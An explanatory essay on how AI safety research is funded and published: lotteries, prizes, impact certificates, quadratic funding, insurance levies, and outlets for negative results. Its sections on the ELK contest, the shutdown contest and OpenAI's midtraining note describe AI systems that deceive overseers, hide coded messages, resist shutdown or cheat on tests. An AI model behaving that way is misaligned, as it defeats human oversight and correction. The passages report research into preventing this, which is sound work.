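In a partial lottery, funders reject the weakest proposals and draw winners at random from the rest. The philosopher Shahar Avin reviews the arguments for this in *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2019). Reviewers can often recognise bad proposals but can't reliably rank the acceptable ones, so careful ranking wastes their time. Ranking also lets their biases, including any against novelty, influence who gets funded, while a draw gives every acceptable idea the same chance.

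Avin's *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) uses a computer simulation to compare peer review with funding that has a random element. It models possible research projects as a landscape, where height represents a project's value and changes as scientists make discoveries. Reviewers judge projects best in areas scientists have already explored, so funding the projects that look most valuable keeps research close to those areas. On large landscapes, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review. The result depended on the landscape's size because exploration is less useful when there is little left to find.

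In the example of the 200 proposals, a reviewer recommended 63, including six good ones. If the funder can afford only 20 of the 63 and chooses them by lottery, it will fund about 1.9 good ones on average, spending $2 million for a benefit of about $2.9 million. If a second review could find three of the good ones, the benefit would be $4.5 million and the lottery would be a mistake. If the second review only added bias against unfamiliar ideas, the lottery would be cheaper and would protect novel proposals.

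New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative research. In *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported using one for other kinds of grants. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so it probably saved reviewers' time more than applicants'.

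From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation combined the two methods in a programme for daring ideas. A jury picked its favourites, and the foundation drew further winners by lot from the other proposals that met its standard. These trials show that funders can run lotteries and that many researchers will tolerate them. They give much less evidence about whether the winning projects produce better research.

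No AI safety funder appears to have tried a lottery. It would suit a programme like the Alignment Project, which had many more applications than it could examine closely. It would be less suitable for a regranting programme, whose main advantage is that regrantors can use their personal knowledge. A lottery would also not help an idea explained so badly that reviewers reject it at the initial screening.

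### Weak projects, few donors and company money

A common objection to all these programmes is that most of what they fund will be poor. EA Funds accepts this and tells donors who dislike it that they may prefer to give elsewhere. It expects a few big successes to make up for the rest. If one grant in 50 succeeds and the average grant is $42,000, each success must be worth $2.1 million for the programme to break even. The Long-Term Future Fund would have needed about 17 successes of that size. It may well have had them, since many organisations got their first funding from it, but nobody has published an estimate of what those organisations achieved because of the grants.

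Weak projects also take up mentors' and reviewers' time, which the break-even figure doesn't include. This is less of a problem for a $650 computing grant than for a year's salary. A funder can limit the problem by starting with a small sum and asking what the researcher has learned before giving more.

These programmes are varied, but few people pay for them. The *ai safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of the 2026 money from the funders it lists, and most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is also one of FAR.AI's main supporters. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four rounds a year.

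Regranting and independent panels can spread decisions among many people even when the money comes from one donor. But if that donor lost interest or changed priorities, several programmes would shrink at once. A researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to the main donors' advisers may also be turned down by several funders that appear to be separate.

AI companies could make the field less dependent on these donors, but they bring interests of their own. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million of the £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outside teams can explore "blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that such work will matter most if today's methods stop working as AI advances. This fits the argument that companies leave exploratory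 work to others because they can't capture enough of the benefit, though OpenAI's contribution shows that a company will sometimes pay for it anyway.

OpenAI also says that its money didn't influence which projects the UK AI Security Institute selected. Applications had closed five months before the government announced the contribution, so the money could hardly have affected who applied. However, the institute told applicants that each funder might score proposals by its own criteria. The institute's interests also shaped the topics. The Alignment Project says that many of its questions are about debate and related methods partly because its own researchers had worked on them.

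Companies have more control when they run a programme themselves. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers own what they produce, but they need the company's written approval before publishing anything that uses its materials or mentions it. The terms list no grounds for refusal. A researcher who found a serious flaw in one of the company's models might need its permission to publish the finding.

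The terms also raise Arrow's paradox again, because applicants give up any claim that their proposals are confidential and the company remains free to develop similar ideas itself. These terms protect the company from lawsuits over ideas its staff already had, but they could discourage someone whose only asset is an unpublished idea.

Industry funds can also narrow the range of topics by choosing which ones to request proposals on. The Frontier Model Forum gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after requesting proposals in biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. These are reasonable priorities, but someone with a new framing of a different problem had no obvious way to apply.

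### What no safety funder has measured

No AI safety funder appears to have checked what happened to its rejected applicants to see how much difference its grants make. Nor does any appear to have compared regrantors with panels, fast decisions with slow ones, or project grants with longer support for the same kind of researcher.

The Alignment Project already has the records to start testing whether its grants help. It turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist after a full assessment, so it could follow them alongside the 60 it funded and see which ideas led to a working method, a useful negative result, or further funding. One round would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%. It would probably miss an effect as small as the one Howell found on firms' chances of getting venture capital, which rose from 10% to 19%. A simple comparison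 would need about 240 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than three times that many grants. If EA Funds still has the rejected applications and the evaluators' scores, it could compare projects that scored above and below the old cut-off without waiting for its new grants to produce results.

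## Prizes, matching funds and levies

A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work, so the funder has to judge the idea early and loses the money if it fails. Prizes and retroactive funding pay once there is completed work to evaluate. Matching schemes and levies can still pay in advance, but they make AI companies, which benefit from the research, cover part of the cost.

### A contest with a clear test

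In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice failed to solve in Wentworth's example. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the imaginary case that contestants worked on. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a robber may tamper with the cameras. People can train the system to answer questions about the diamond, but only by rewarding answers they believe are right. A system that reports its own information about the diamond would do as well in that training as one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. If a robber takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the second system will report that the diamond is safe.

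Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest system. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had listed. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. ARC also offered money for new counterexamples and for clarifying the problem. Contestants could email a rough outline to ask whether they were on the right track.

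The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK contest, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded no $50,000 prizes, but gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

None of the main approaches solved the problem. Fifteen individuals and a team of three proposed the most popular one, which rewarded the system for giving answers that helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are useful. But a dishonest system could help the second AI by hiding information in its choice of words. Better versions prevented this and won prizes. ARC replied that the system could still make up details that the camera can't confirm or rule out, and use them as a code.

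Another proposal assumed that honest answers should change little when the world changes little. Suppose the robber puts up the picture in one second, then half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest system would describe the last two attempts almost identically, while the other system would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the meaning.

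The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that several contest entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. The next paper on the problem listed on its blog was about formalising the presumption of independence, which was not among the contest's main families of proposals. The direct gain in research therefore looks small. But ARC had also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute, so a fair assessment would also count the entrants who later did useful work.

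### Contests without a clear test

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests in 2022 and 2023 on less precisely defined problems. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, such as a maze agent that seeks red things instead of doors. The other was about the shutdown problem of how to build a useful system that lets people switch it off. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest. The organisers asked for entries of about 500 words and mainly wanted to reach people new to alignment research. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

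AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes worth $61,000 in total, according to its winners' announcement. The largest, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for a set of theorems about agents and shutdown, and a proposed solution to the problem they describe. Roughly, the theorems imply that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. In 2024, he and several colleagues trained simple simulated agents this way.

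Some of the money went to much earlier-stage work. John Wentworth, one of the judges, called the idea behind an entry that won $5,000 interesting and new to him, though it had little technical development. He did not find the proposal in an entry that won $11,000 particularly promising, but thought its author understood one part of the problem unusually well. One honourable mention went to Jan Betley, whose group reported emergent misalignment two years later. The contest may not have contributed to that finding, but the award shows that judges can notice a promising researcher from a short essay.

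A prize can therefore reward rough ideas if the judges are willing to rely on their own opinions. Commenters on the announcement worried about how this would look to outsiders. One looked quickly at the four judges' records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. Another thought that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look suspicious to established researchers. The organisers replied that they would have preferred precise criteria, but that nobody had defined the problems well enough. ARC had a clearer test, but it also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of its contest.

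New framings are harder to reward with a prize, because the funder has to say what the prize is for. Nobody could have offered one for solving inner alignment before someone had described the problem. AI Alignment Awards invited new ways of thinking about its two problems, but researchers could not enter work on a third. One commenter, who had worked on the shutdown problem for years, thought its technical side was mostly solved. He saw how to make companies use the solutions as the open question, and wanted essays on that instead.

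A funder can also offer prizes for work on a broader question. Open Philanthropy reported that its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered first prizes of $50,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. A contest like this can reward a new framing, but only if its author has already worked it out well enough to persuade the judges.

### Who pays when an idea fails

Suppose an idea takes $20,000 of work to test and has a 10% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the funder loses the $20,000 under a grant, but the researcher loses it under a prize. The prize would therefore have to be more than $200,000 to make the attempt worthwhile on average, and someone without savings may refuse even then. As a result, contests favour people who already have a salary, or ideas that need only a few evenings' thought.

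A prize can get a funder a lot of work cheaply. If each of ARC's 197 entries took 25 hours, the work would have cost about $740,000 at the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers. ARC paid $274,000. But much of the work was duplicated because so many contestants had the same idea. ARC tried to limit this by publishing some counterexamples while the contest was open.

Contestants may also lose interest. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the discussion site LessWrong. Its organisers noted problems including a lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

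### Selling a share of the credit

Retroactive funding pays for work after its value has become clear, so no one has to specify a problem in advance. ARC did this on a small scale when it paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest. They didn't know the money was coming, so it could not have motivated the original work, but it might encourage others who expect similar payments.

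A researcher who needs money now can't live on a payment that may come in five years. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by bringing in an investor:

1. The researcher issues a certificate for her project, which entitles its owner to whatever a later buyer pays for the results.
2. An investor buys the certificate, and the researcher uses the money to do the work.
3. Other people build on the results or drop them, and the project's value becomes clearer.
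4. A philanthropic buyer who thinks the project did enough good buys the certificate. If no one does, the investor loses the money.

Suppose a pilot costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of producing something for which a buyer would pay $1 million. The certificate is worth $100,000 on average, so an investor should buy it. The funder no longer has to recognise a good idea in advance, and investors who are good at doing so can profit. In principle, the pilot could be as unconventional as the researcher likes.

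The first objection is that the buyer may never appear. If the investor thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will be buying certificates in five years, the expected payment falls to $50,000. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth about $31,000 today, so the investor doesn't fund the pilot. A large funder could reduce the uncertainty by setting aside money for future purchases, but that would leave less for grants now. The chance that AI develops too fast for safety research to help makes a late payment worth even less.

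The price of a certificate also can't fall below zero, so investors don't pay for the harm a project does. A project with equal chances of doing $1 million of good and $3 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average. But an investor would expect to receive $500,000 from it, and so would pay $100,000 to start it. This is a serious problem for safety research that also advances capabilities. A buyer could refuse to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, but then someone would still have to judge early ideas.

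Trials of impact certificates have been small. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects in 2015, and in 2023 Manifund hosted a trial in which investors backed forecasting projects. Neither was mainly about AI safety research, so they provide little evidence about whether investors would pay for rough ideas in that field. New framings would also be hard to price. *Risks from Learned Optimization* influenced a lot of later work, but a buyer would have had to decide how much of that work's value to credit to the paper's framing before anyone knew whether the danger it described was real.

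### Matching what companies give

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019), uses a matching fund to counter free-riding. If contributor $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2.$$

If four companies each give $1 million, the square root of each contribution is 1,000, and the four roots add up to 4,000. The project receives the square of that sum, $16 million, of which the matching fund pays $12 million. If only one company gives, and it gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the matching fund adds nothing.

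The formula comes from Samuelson's condition. An extra dollar from company $i$ raises the project's total by $\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\,/\sqrt{c_i}$ dollars, which is $4 in the example with four companies. The company should keep giving until its last dollar brings it a dollar's worth of benefit. At that point, one more dollar of research is worth

$$b_i' = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

to that company. Adding this up over all the companies gives exactly 1, the cost of that dollar, so the condition holds as long as nobody else benefits.

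Without the match, at least three organisations would have to agree to share the cost of the $100,000 pilot, which is worth $40,000 to each of ten organisations. With the match, two could start it by giving $25,000 each. If all ten contributed, each would need to give only $1,000, and the matching fund would add $90,000.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using this method to fund safety research with money from AI developers. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee based on the risk of disasters too large for private insurers. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would pay respondents more for answers that were surprisingly common. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

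Some of the fees would go into the matching fund. Developers and their partner research institutions would propose projects, and developers would choose which to support. They would have a reason to choose well, because research that reduced the estimated risks would also reduce their fees. Trout therefore thinks the government would need to do little vetting.

Companies could cheat by supporting one another's projects. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $1 million on an in-house project. If each funds only its own project, neither gets a match. If each gives half of its money to the other's project, each project receives $2 million. A single company could also pose as four contributors and turn $4 million into $16 million. Trout says that the scheme would need basic defences against collusion and fraud, and that both the survey method and quadratic funding need more testing. Only a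 few companies train the largest models, which makes a secret agreement easier to arrange but also gives the government fewer companies to watch.

Even without cheating, quadratic funding would favour ideas that several companies already like. An unusual idea with one enthusiastic supporter would get no match, whereas one supporter is enough under regranting. The government would also choose which disasters to ask about in its survey. A researcher with a new framing of a danger that isn't on that list would struggle to show companies that the work could lower their fees.

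### An insurer owned by its customers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), Trout favours requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

Such a mutual could work as a joint research venture, because its members would share the savings when research prevented an accident. In the earlier example of two projects, a company turned down a $100,000 exploratory project because it would gain only $80,000. If four members each gained that much, the project would be worth $320,000 to the group, so the mutual would fund it and every member could use the results.

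A mutual insurer saves money from research only on claims it would otherwise have to pay. Suppose research reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the policy covers up to $10 billion of damage and the disaster would cause at least that much, the research saves the insurer an average of $10 million a year. If the policy covers only $1 billion, the average saving is $1 million a year, however much larger the damage would be. Raising the limit increases the saving but also gives developers less reason to be careful. Trout says insurance is useful as regulation only where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

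The mutual would also have to decide which research was likely to reduce claims. That is easier for an improvement to a known safety test than for a rough idea. The mutual could fund some exploratory research because its members would share the benefit, but its managers would find such research as hard to judge as any other funder would.

### A fee for speeding up the race

Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary levy in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A matchmaker would pair AI companies that want to share computing power, data or discoveries, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. A Pigouvian fee makes people pay for the harm they cause to others. In this case, the companies' cooperation causes harm by bringing powerful AI closer and leaving less time for safety research.

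Kapelko builds on a model in which companies may race to deploy a system even when they should expect to lose by it. Deployment costs $I$, and an unsafe system does damage $D$. Safety research has a probability $\pi$ of making the system safe, and the company that comes second gets a share $S$ of its value. Fear of coming second makes companies deploy once the system's value reaches $V_P$, but the winner breaks even only at $V_S$:

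$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}, \qquad V_S = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

If the cost is $10 billion, the damage is $100 billion, second place gets a 25% share and the chance of safety is 80%, companies deploy at $25 billion even though they need $50 billion to break even. If research raises the chance of safety to 95%, both thresholds fall to about $21 billion, closing the gap between them. In Kapelko's model, a steady flow of fees eventually funds enough safety research to close this gap.

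Participation is voluntary, so a deal has to be worth more to the companies than its fee. Kapelko expects this to hold comfortably for large companies, but it may not when the danger is great. Suppose a deal would be worth $800 million to two companies but would reduce the chance of a safe outcome by two percentage points. If the possible damage is $100 billion, the fee should be $2 billion, so the companies would turn the deal down. The public would be better off without the deal, but alignment research would get no money from it.

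Kapelko worries most that some of the research would advance capabilities. The fees would then speed up the race they were meant to make safer, and if too much of the work had this effect, arranging more deals would not help. Kapelko therefore thinks a new matchmaker needs to find safe projects more urgently than it needs start-up money.

The proposed check measures how closely the funded work tracks models' general ability across many benchmarks. This could help with established methods that already have test scores. A rough idea has no scores, so a cautious fund would have to guess or leave it out. For example, nobody could have applied the check to the debate method in 2018, because no one had yet trained a model to debate.

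## Publishing unfinished work

A funded idea can turn out well and still help nobody else if its author never writes it up. Writing takes time that the author could spend on the next experiment, readers get most of the benefit, and employers and funders mostly reward finished papers.

Suppose a researcher has spent a month on an idea that half worked. She could describe it in a research note, a short, informal publication of unfinished or small results. The note would take 20 hours to write and would save 30 other researchers two hours each. The comments and recognition it brought her would be worth five hours of her time. Together, she and the other researchers would gain 65 hours from 20 hours of work, but she would lose 15, so she moves on to her next idea without writing the note.

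Well-funded teams can leave research unpublished too. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* (2025), Naomi Bashkansky recalled joining OpenAI's alignment team in January 2025 and finding more safety research than expected. But the research "didn't really have a place to go". It was often too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers didn't use LessWrong.

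### Papers or more research

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how much effort to spend making their work legible to academics. Those who favour conference papers think that researchers who talk only to people they already know miss strangers who could use or improve their ideas. Some add, more cynically, that obscurity protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to talk to them first and nobody with more experience finds their mistakes.

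The cynical argument is weak because anyone can read a forum post for free, and a researcher who publishes only on forums may lose credit to someone who later puts the same idea in a paper. More likely, people find preparing papers tedious and exaggerate the effort involved, or papers really do take more effort than they are worth.

One proposed remedy is for funders to require legible work. Critics reply that thousands of academics already work under that requirement, so adding a dozen more would change little.

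Supporters of papers answer that publication is a public good, so authors who consider only their own time will publish too little. Opponents think researchers already put too much into papers, because jobs and grants reward visible signs of progress more than progress itself. Academics complain about colleagues who split one result into several papers or chase fashionable topics. One participant in the debate thought that aiming at a conference would, for some projects, at least halve how much researchers learn and explain to colleagues.

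The research that a paper displaces is also a public good, so the public-good argument can't settle whether to write the paper. Suppose turning the note into a conference paper would take 100 hours and save 50 new readers four hours each, or 200 hours in total. The paper would save more time than it takes, but the researcher should still leave the note as it is if the same 100 hours of research would produce another finding that saves the field 300 hours.

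Both sides may be right about different people. University researchers may write too many papers because they need them to get jobs. People whose money and reputation come entirely from the AI safety community have little reason to write for outsiders, so they may write too few. They may also convince themselves they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly see that they are repeating work from another field.

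Researchers can reach people outside their field with less effort by writing a post without jargon and emailing it to those whose work it discusses. One researcher who did this with neuroscientists was confident that it had reached far more of them than papers would have, but others replied that few people are so proactive.

Researchers can also post a citable preprint without peer review. Converting a forum post that already reads like a paper may take less than an hour, but moderators have rejected some hasty conversions. Language models can now do much of the formatting. They are less reliable at making a paper clear, as Kirgis and colleagues found with their agents.

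### Where unfinished work can appear

The quickest outlets are the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where readers vote and comment on posts. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal, compared the existing outlets while planning it. They found that forum posts spread very fast but get uneven feedback, and only the most popular get careful expert review. They thought workshops filtered papers poorly, cost a lot to attend, and did little for an academic career. The founders have a reason to stress these faults because their journal will compete with these outlets.

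Conference papers bring more academic credit but take longer. AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, took full papers for its 2026 alignment track until 1 August 2025 and announced final decisions on 8 November, 14 weeks later.

AI companies also publish smaller pieces of research. Anthropic's interpretability team has published informal monthly updates, which inspired a similar series at Google DeepMind. In 2024 the Google DeepMind team posted first steps, small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet "meet our bar for a paper".

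OpenAI opened its alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* compares the blog to a lab notebook and promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas its researchers are still exploring. But the posts are supposed to be rigorous, and people from any part of the company can write them.

| Outlet | What it accepts | Who reviews it | Credit it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
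| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Work at almost any stage | Readers who choose to comment | Reputation within AI safety |
| Workshops | Short or preliminary papers | Reviewers, often lightly | Contacts, but little academic credit |
| Conferences | Finished papers | Reviewers from a limited pool | A formal publication |
| Informal updates from Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Small findings from their own teams | Colleagues and readers | Reputation for the team and company |
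| OpenAI's alignment blog | Early or narrow work from its own staff | No published process | Reputation for the researchers and company |
| Alignment Journal | Finished work that improves understanding of AI | Paid experts | A permanent, citable publication |

In the discussion of Bashkansky's announcement, someone from Google DeepMind said its safety researchers mostly post informal work directly to the two forums, and thought a separate site helped the company's reputation more than it helped readers. That may be true, but a company that gains reputation from small results has more reason to release them. OpenAI also agreed to copy its posts to the forums. A more serious limitation is that the company chooses what to release, so outsiders can't tell which results stay private.

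### One note from OpenAI's blog

Language models learn from internet text that includes many stories about AI turning against people, and some researchers worry that models will learn to behave the same way. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on invented documents about misbehaving AI made it misbehave more, and that documents about well-behaved AI might make it misbehave less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a note from March 2026, tested whether these effects survive the later training that commercial models go through.

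The team started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the good action and another on 230,000 in which it chooses the bad one. The third version skipped this stage, called midtraining because it comes between general training on text and the final training. All three then got the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The team left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect.

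On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the version trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. But this difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both versions did at least as well as the one that had skipped midtraining. The team also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them impossible coding problems to see whether they would cheat. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

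On one test, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The team had no good explanation. They suggested that reading about misbehaviour might make the problem more salient to a model and later help it learn good behaviour faster, but they did not test this.

The note also leaves open whether more documents, other kinds of documents, or earlier training on them would work better. The team did not check whether midtraining changes how often models notice that they are being tested. A journal reviewer might well have asked for some of these experiments, and for more than one training run per version. But another company considering the same documents can already use the main finding, that their effect may not carry over to realistic situations. Other groups can also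 take up the open questions without waiting for OpenAI.

### A negative result that changed a research programme

When researchers don't publish negative results, a useless method can look like a success. If 20 teams test such a method and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck, on average one team will get one. If only that team publishes, readers see one success and no failures.

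Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 as an informal post. The results led the team to change its priorities, but they did not think the work was a good fit for a paper. A sparse autoencoder translates a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare these features with, so the team tested whether the method helped with a practical task. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that the detector had not seen in training.

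A linear probe, a simple detector trained directly on the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on the new disguises. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's features couldn't learn its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

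The autoencoder did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which could have misled the detectors. Smith and colleagues therefore kept it as a tool for exploring data, but they suggested that the field had over-invested in such autoencoders, based on their own results and those of several other groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which reported some of those other results, appeared at a major machine learning conference, so negative results can earn academic credit too.

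Kantamneni and colleagues had also posted early results online. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their findings became "substantially more negative" in the months between that post and the paper. People who read only the post may still overrate the method.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what Google DeepMind's experiment showed. He argued that even if an autoencoder identified every concept perfectly, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not handle new disguises any better. He thought the result showed the limits of interpretability for this task more than a fault in autoencoders. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change. Another researcher in the exchange had already moved away from this kind of interpretability after working on early experiments.

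In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, describing a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems with measurable progress, and calling on other researchers to join. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work in this direction. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, so the number doesn't show how many people the negative results persuaded.

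LessWrong's editors featured Smith and colleagues' post partly because it reported negative results, but other useful findings have attracted less attention. A commenter on the post recalled a 2023 project which found that linear probes mostly relied on accidental patterns in the data, and that a simpler method was better for steering a model's behaviour. These findings appeared only in one figure of a paper on another subject, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own paper.

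### A journal that pays reviewers

In September 2026, the Alignment Journal began inviting selected researchers to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors want more negative results, including proofs that something is impossible, refutations of published claims, and failed attempts to make an idea mathematically precise, if the researcher can explain the failure. The journal also accepts conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong".

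Much early-stage work would still not qualify. The editors plan to reject benchmark papers without review. They plan to do the same with essays that propose a research agenda, unless the essay makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They want each paper's main claim to matter beyond any particular model or dataset. *Risks from Learned Optimization* might have met this standard, but OpenAI's midtraining note probably would not. Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, also worried that publishing in fields with less objective standards could harm a new technical journal's reputation.

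The journal's founders think expert attention is scarce partly because reviewers get little reward for their work. They consider it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with their estimate of $50,000 to $200,000 to produce a typical American research paper. Under a draft pay scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The abstract saves later readers some of the work of judging the paper.

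A trial at a 2025 conference cost about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the abstracts, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions. The journal has not yet shown whether payment produces better reviews. A funder could try something similar with research notes, perhaps by paying an expert a few hundred dollars to comment publicly on a promising one.

Some journals in other sciences accept registered reports, where they judge a study's question and method before anyone knows the result, so a negative result doesn't hurt the author's chance of publication. In the discussion of MacKinlay and Riedel's *An Alignment Journal coming soon* (2026), a reader asked whether the new journal would accept them. A member of the journal's team thought this was probably a low priority, because the journal's mostly theoretical subjects should suffer less from publication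 bias. The journal also had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments.

No AI safety journal appears to offer registered reports. They would suit exploratory research with a settled method, such as testing an existing technique on a new problem, but would be less useful for early-stage research whose question may change after the first week.

### Polish and the cost of sorting

Posting a draft without editing it saves the author time, but readers take longer to understand it. Suppose the author saves ten hours and each reader needs 15 more minutes. With twenty readers, the extra reading time totals five hours, so posting the draft makes sense. With a hundred readers, it totals 25 hours, and the author should have edited the draft. A researcher could therefore post a rough version first and rewrite it only if people take an interest.

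Readers outside the field who might have been interested may give up on a rough version, and the author would never find out. Forum posts often rely on private vocabulary and assume that readers know earlier debates. Outsiders have also complained that the writers ignore existing research. One cited forum discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before.

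One suggestion is that writers label each post with its purpose, such as clarifying a subject or just getting an idea out. Readers then know what to expect, but the label doesn't make the argument easier to follow.

AI-written text makes good posts harder to find. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes on each of 100 posts and finds 20 worth reading. Each good post takes 50 minutes to find. If 400 worthless AI-written posts are added, that rises to more than four hours, and many researchers will stop looking. Rough notes written by humans could lose the most readers. Careful prose used to be some evidence of careful work, but a language model can now produce such prose in seconds.

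A reader of MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement proposed that authors pay a deposit, which would go to the reviewers if the submission proved worthless. A member of the journal's team liked the idea but expected it to cause trouble with the institutions that employ many authors. The reader then suggested requiring deposits only from independent researchers. This would put the cost on people who often have the least money, and who already have trouble getting strangers to read their work.

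The simplest defence is for editors to reject bad submissions themselves. A participant in the same discussion pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and doesn't seem to have been overrun. The Alignment Journal is also developing AI tools for peer review. One existing service charges $30 to $50 for a detailed AI report on a paper. Reports on the 400 worthless posts would cost at least $12,000, while an expert paid $150 an hour could spend ten minutes skimming each one for a total of $10,000. Detailed AI reports are therefore more useful for improving promising papers than for screening large numbers of submissions.

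### Keeping ideas private

Some people oppose early publication because ideas about AI may help others build dangerous systems sooner. They point out that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe. Research on how models work could help with both. If safety researchers already have more of the ideas they need, publishing will help capabilities researchers more. On this view, researchers should share ideas only with trusted colleagues. Labeling an idea dangerous doesn't make it safe to post, because the label draws attention to it.

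One reply to the concern that publishing safety research speeds up capabilities uses a rough calculation. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and the two groups are equally skilled. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about 10%. Publishing safety research should help capabilities less than that, while keeping it private could, for example, halve the speed of safety research.

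The comparison depends on two numbers. Let $g$ be the proportion by which publishing safety research speeds up capabilities, and $d$ the proportion by which secrecy slows down safety. If what matters is whether safety research succeeds before dangerous systems arrive, secrecy helps only if

$$(1-d)(1+g) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

If publishing speeds up capabilities research by 10%, secrecy helps only if it slows safety research by less than about 9%. If secrecy halves the speed of safety research, it helps only if publishing would more than double the speed of capabilities research.

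The 10% limit assumes that safety research helps capabilities no more than direct work on capabilities would. RLHF may be an exception, since a widely useful idea can have an effect out of proportion to the number of people who worked on it. The limit also relies on a guess that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one. If the ratio is twenty to one, the limit falls to about 5%.

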